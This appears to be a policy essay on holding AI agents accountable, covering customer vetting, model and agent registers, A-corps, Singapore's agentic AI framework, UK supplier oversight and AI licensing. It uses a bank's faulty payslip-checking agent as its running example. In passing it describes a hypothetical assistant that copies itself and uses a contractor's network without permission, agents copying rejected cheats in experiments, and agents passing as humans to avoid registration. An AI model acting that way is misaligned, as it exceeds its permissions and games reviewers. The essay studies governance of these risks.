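AI developers have begun to restrict access in a similar way. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes one underlying model released as two products. Fable 5.2 is generally available, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2. Dicamba has a comparable split, since the special restrictions cover only the products for spraying over resistant crops. Dozens of other dicamba products are sold for other uses, as the weed scientist Aaron Hager notes in IPM Newsroom's *Pesticides can drift for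 miles, injuring plants*.

A request to find the weak point in a piece of software looks the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker, and the EU's risk tiers can't easily solve this problem. Vetting customers avoids it, because the developer checks once who is asking and doesn't have to guess the purpose of each request. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also watch for misuse and cut a customer off the same day, whereas a pesticide maker has no control over a drum it has sold.

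The older regimes require both vetting and a named responsible person. Under this arrangement, Anthropic vets an organisation, but no American law obliges that organisation to name someone who answers for how its staff use the model. Anthropic also decides for itself who qualifies, whereas a state certifies pesticide applicators and the FBI checks laboratory staff, and neither earns anything from the sale. A developer has a commercial reason to accept customers, though it would also suffer badly if one of them used its model in a major attack. The invented company that got a radioactive materials licence shows how little a paper application proves.

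Vetting also does nothing to prevent harm from ordinary uses. The bank in the lending example would pass any sensible check, and it could treat applicants unfairly without dangerous abilities.

### Copies and scale

Older regimes control access at a physical point, such as a pharmacy counter or a pesticide dealer's warehouse. Software has no such point once a copy is outside the developer's control. A stolen radioactive source is missing from its shelf, but someone who copies a model's files leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't vet later users or recall the copies.

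Germs are the closest older parallel to AI models because a single vial can supply a whole laboratory once someone grows the contents. This is one reason the law controls their possession and transfer so tightly. But growing anthrax takes equipment and skill, while copying a model file takes neither. Running a very large model does still require expensive computers.

The other half of the arrangement, a person who answers for the use, works less well at scale. A certified pesticide applicator can cover only as much land as one sprayer can reach in the legal hours. A vetted organisation could run 500 AI agents at once, and a supervisor who divided an eight-hour day among them would have less than a minute for each. That might still count as supervision under the pesticide law, which requires only that the supervisor be available if needed.

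The agents would also affect one another, as they did in the experiments on teams, so a careful user could contribute to harm that no single user caused. Agents can leave logs, which should make it easier to trace who did what than it is with dicamba vapour, which carries no record of the field it came from. But the logs would belong to several firms, and in the lending example the bank doesn't even have a contract with the firm that checks the payslips.

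## How could the two approaches be combined for AI agents?

In the lending example, a fourth firm checks payslips for the bank's agent but has no contract with the bank. Suppose the firm updates its checker, and the new version mistakes genuine payslips from one payroll company for altered ones. If that company prepares payslips for 2% of the bank's 1,000 daily applicants, the lending agent wrongly recommends refusing 20 people a day. After ten working days, busy loan officers may have refused all 200, and landlords and employers who use the same checker will have turned away others.

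The fourth firm knows about the update and the bank's lending manager knows about the loans, but neither knows about both. Several recent proposals would connect the two by linking each AI agent to someone who can act on its mistakes, much as American law puts certified applicators in charge of using the most dangerous pesticides.

### Registering models and agents

Governments keep registers of cars, companies, pesticides and medical devices, partly so that officials and courts can find who is responsible for them. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes similar registers for the most advanced AI models and for AI agents.

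To put a model on the register, developers would tell the government how much computing power and data they used, where the data came from, what tests they ran and what dangers they know of. They wouldn't have to meet any standard, and the government would keep the information confidential. Commercial customers would have to check that a model is on the register, just as employers check that a new employee may legally work in the country. Officials could therefore take a dangerous model off the market by suspending its registration, which would force its business customers to stop using it.

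Officials would learn a lot from this about the model inside the lending agent but nothing about payslips. Hadfield's agent register would be more useful to the refused applicants. Anyone who wants to sue a company can look up its official address without tracking down its shareholders, but an AI agent has no such address. Hadfield wants highly autonomous agents to have a public identity linked to a person or company who can be served with court papers. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check that its registration is valid.

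The bank's logs would then contain the payslip checker's registration number, and a refused applicant's lawyer could trace the fourth firm without relying on the vendor. The EU's database of high-risk systems may not allow this, because it will list the vendor's lending agent but not necessarily a checker whose maker sells it for detecting fraud.

A register would identify the firm but wouldn't show that its update had gone wrong. Officials could suspend the checker everywhere at once, but only after someone noticed the fault, and the suspension would also affect landlords whose tenants use other payroll companies. Officials couldn't tell who else had received bad verdicts unless the register also recorded which agents work together.

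### Why finding the owner may not be enough

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. The copies consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these agents has used a defence contractor's network without permission, but nobody can establish which agent did it or on whose behalf.

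The law would have to establish two kinds of identity, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" and "thick". Thin identity means connecting an agent's action to a human. Thick identity means telling one agent from another and recognising it over time as a single actor with consistent goals. Hadfield's register mainly provides thin identity.

Arbel and colleagues think this is too little because the owner may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. Even an owner within reach may have been careful and still failed to foresee what the agent would do. They compare this to a legal system that could punish only Walmart when one of its employees went on a killing spree. Walmart should be held liable if it could have prevented the killings, but the employee was in a much better position to prevent them. They therefore want penalties that fall on the agent itself. This assumes only that an agent pursues goals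 and will avoid actions that would leave it without the means to achieve them, not that it can feel fear or regret.

A penalty has to hit the right agent, however, which is difficult when agents copy themselves, merge and disappear. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run:

1. The owners set up the A-corp, and a public registry records who they are and the digital key that identifies it.
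2. An AI manager holds the master key and gives other agents limited permissions, for instance to spend up to $100.
3. Anyone dealing with one of these agents checks its permission against the registry. A purchase above the limit fails, like a card payment over the credit limit.
4. If an agent causes harm, the victim sues the A-corp, which pays from its own money.

Courts would then never have to work out where one agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to share their keys only with agents that have the same goals, because a bad choice would waste money they need for computing. A-corps that chose badly would go bankrupt.

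The first three steps use ordinary security technology, and the bank could benefit from them without believing the rest. The fourth is more speculative because nobody has yet run an A-corp, so there is no evidence that AI managers would protect their budgets from lawsuits as a sensible company does. In Vaid's experiments, some agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. That is only weak evidence against the idea, because those agents lost nothing when the cheats were rejected.

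An A-corp may also have too little money to pay the claims against it. If the payslip checker were an A-corp with £50,000, and each of the 200 refused applicants had lost £500, the claims would total £100,000 and half of that would go unpaid. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owners' losses to what they had invested, though courts can sometimes make owners pay more, and lawmakers could remove the limit.

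### An owner for every agent

Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed the field soon afterwards in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* and thought Singapore's was the only formal framework. It is guidance for companies that use agents, and the government revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies.

Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published the current version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in 2026. The framework recommends giving each agent a unique identity that others can verify. It also recommends that a central system issue these identities and track each agent's permissions, so that forgotten agents don't keep running. Employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

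The framework doesn't require a named person. A company may tie an agent to a human user, a department or another agent that supervises it. But a department can't lose a licence, and a supervising agent also needs someone to answer for it. Some companies are more specific. The consultancy PwC Singapore, one of the framework's case studies, uses three agents to draft reports, and a "use case owner" remains accountable for using them responsibly and making sure that people check the drafts.

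Suppose the bank goes as far as PwC and names an owner for its lending agent, who reports to the senior manager in charge of lending. The owner can see every application and every verdict from the payslip checker, though not how the checker reached it. If the bank normally refuses 200 people a day, 20 extra refusals on the first day could look like random variation. An owner who happened to sort the refusals by payroll company would see the problem almost immediately.

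The owner could then disconnect the checker and have staff examine payslips, which would stop the harm at this bank. But the owner couldn't make the fourth firm repair the checker, and might not know which landlords to warn. IMDA acknowledges that agents are harder to test when they cross company boundaries, and advises companies to get commitments on transparency, security and logging from their suppliers. The bank would have to get the fourth firm's commitments through its vendor, and this kind of chain failed at TSB.

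### 400 agents and 200 hours

A bank that uses agents widely could have hundreds of them. If one person owned 400 agents and spent 30 minutes a week reviewing each, the reviews would take 200 hours a week, which is full-time work for five people.

Sorting the agents by risk helps. Another of Singapore's case studies, the software company Dayos, does this with requests to its IT department. An agent handles the easiest 60% itself, such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, an engineer must approve what the agent proposes. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. If the bank's agents divided in the same proportions, their owner might review them like this:

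| Risk | Agents | Weekly review of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 240 | 5 minutes | 20 hours |
| Medium | 120 | 30 minutes | 60 hours |
| High | 40 | 90 minutes | 60 hours |
| All | 400 | | 140 hours |

The saving is only 30%, because the dangerous agents should get more than the original half hour. The bank would still need three or four people.

In half an hour, the lending agent's owner could recheck perhaps ten of the week's 5,000 recommendations. If 2% of them were wrong because of the payslip fault, the owner would have about an 18% chance of finding even one mistake. Rechecking ten refusals instead would raise that to about 60%, because all the mistakes are among the refusals. Owners therefore need to know which recommendations to check, as well as having time to check them. IMDA concedes that constant human oversight is impractical at scale. It recommends automatic alerts,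 and records of how often human reviewers overrule the agents and how quickly they decide.

### Direct powers over shared suppliers

If the model's developer, rather than the fourth firm, had released the faulty update, hundreds of banks might have had the same problem on the same day. British regulators can already deal directly with some suppliers of this size. Their critical third parties regime has been in force since January 2025 and covers companies whose failure could threaten the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury chooses the companies, usually on the regulators' recommendation, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*.

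The regulators can require these suppliers to test how they would cope with a crisis, assess themselves, undergo expert reviews, and report incidents to the regulators and affected firms, as Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains. Banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers, so the lending manager still has a duty to take reasonable steps.

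The Treasury named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four suppliers in July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although the House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked the Treasury to include the major AI providers by the end of 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*).

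Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models through their clouds, but regulators oversee only the services that the whole financial system depends on. The government expects the list to stay short. A Bank of England and FCA survey found outside suppliers' AI in 53% of financial firms' high-materiality systems, broadly the ones that matter most to the business (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

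The EU may start supervising AI developers sooner. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December expected specialist developers to come under direct oversight. The EU would oversee them through its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers technology suppliers to financial firms.

Direct powers would let the lending manager learn of a serious incident without waiting for the vendor. As a last resort, regulators can prohibit a supplier from serving financial firms, but if many banks depend on that supplier, a ban could cause the disruption the regime is meant to prevent.

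The payslip firm is probably too small for the regime, and its landlords and employers are outside financial regulation. The regime also mainly covers services that break down, so wrong answers from a checker that keeps running might not count as an incident.

### Licensing the AI system itself

Some physicians would treat the AI system as the practitioner. In a 2025 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed licensing clinical AI roughly as states license doctors and nurses. A system would have to prove its competence, keep to a defined scope of practice and work under supervision at first. A licensing body could discipline it. Utah tried something similar in January 2026, when it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions. Human doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

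A licence would solve one problem with risk tiers, because a licensing board would decide what the system may do, regardless of how its maker advertised it. The bank's agent might get a licence for consumer loans of up to £10,000 after a test on 10,000 old applications, and for three months an officer would recheck everything it did. The board would receive complaints from every bank that used the agent, so it might notice a faulty update before any single bank did, and it could suspend the licence.

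But a model that changes every few weeks is more like a series of doctors using one certificate than a single doctor, so its licence would need renewing after every update, like the engineer's seal in Sharma's plan. Suspending a licensed model would also stop every copy at once, including those doing good work, whereas suspending a doctor affects only that doctor's patients.

Doctors are careful partly because they fear losing their licences, but if an AI system lost its licence, the company would bear the loss. In practice, an AI system's licence would work much like product approval, with a narrower purpose and more frequent checks.

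Someone would also have to run the tests. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest that governments license competing private firms for this kind of work. The government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum error rate, and the firms would work out how to achieve and check it. Developers would choose which firm to use, so the government would have to watch for firms that attract customers by being lenient, as steamboat inspectors did in the 1840s.

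### Duties addressed to the agent

Faroldi doubts that regulators can assess general agents as products and would address legal norms to the agents directly. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could work without deciding whether an AI system is conscious. It treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate. An agent could sign contracts and pay damages without having a vote.

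Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, because the owner may be far away or hidden behind other companies. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harmed someone, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

The comparison with ships is weaker than it looks, because a ship is valuable and can be in only one port, while an agent may own nothing and someone may have another copy of its software. The law would also have to require agents to hold money or insurance, as Hadfield points out. The idea makes most sense for agents with no owner to sue. In the lending example, the fourth firm exists and can pay, so giving its checker legal duties might only help the firm avoid its own duties.

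### When both agents do their jobs

Suppose instead that the payslip checker works exactly as its maker intended. It returns "probably altered" whenever it estimates the chance of alteration at above 60%. The lending agent treats this as proof of fraud and recommends refusing the loan. Even if the checker's estimates are accurate, as many as 40 of every 100 applicants it flags could be honest.

Even if both agents were registered and licensed and had diligent owners, the applicants would still lose their loans. The checker's owner knows what "probably altered" means but not how the bank uses it, while the lending agent's owner knows how the bank uses it but not what it means. So neither would have a reason to stop their own agent, although each could.

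Someone therefore has to be responsible for the connection as well as for the agents. Here that could be the vendor, which arranged the connection and could have asked what the verdict meant. The registry that Arbel and colleagues describe might also help if an agent's public permissions covered how others may use its output. The checker's entry could then allow others to use a verdict to request more documents, but not to refuse a loan.

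This is harder if the lending agent chose the checker itself that morning from hundreds of registered ones, because no human connected the two. The bank could limit the agent to an approved list, though it would lose some flexibility. But if an applicant's agent negotiates with the bank's, neither side can choose the other's agent in advance.

### Cost, privacy and evasion

Arbel and colleagues expect each check of an agent's identity to take only 100 to 300 milliseconds, so an agent that contacted 20 others about a loan would spend at most six seconds on checks. Human review would be far more expensive. At £40 an hour, 200 hours of review a week would cost about £416,000 a year, which a large bank could easily afford but a small lender might not. Supervising suppliers also costs money, and British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover it, according to Financial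 News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If the suppliers have to pay, they may pass the cost on to the banks.

The privacy objection is more serious for individuals than for banks. Someone's personal agent might book a clinic appointment, donate to a political party and look for a new job in one afternoon, and a register that tied each action to the agent's owner would record that person's life in detail. Arbel and colleagues answer that a business would see only the agent's credential, just as a shop sees a valid card, and that investigators could find the owner's name later if needed. But they also want the ownership of A-corps to be public, with changes recorded as they are for land, so a shopkeeper could look up the name. Lawmakers would have to choose between an open register, which helps victims, and a closed one, which protects users'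 privacy.

Criminals won't register their agents voluntarily, and some of their customers will avoid asking whether the agents are registered. Arbel and colleagues would therefore put duties on both the owners of agents and those who deal with them, so that a business that dealt with an unregistered agent could share the liability for any harm. They would also accept a lighter version that covered only high-risk fields such as finance and health care. Registration works only if owners are properly checked, as the case of the invented company with a radioactive materials licence showed.

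An agent may most easily avoid the rules by passing as a human. Arbel and colleagues would not require people to identify themselves any more than they do now, and IMDA describes agents that can scroll, click and type in a browser as a person does. An applicant's agent could log in to the bank's website with the applicant's password and fill in the loan form. The bank wouldn't know it was dealing with an agent, so it wouldn't check for a registration.
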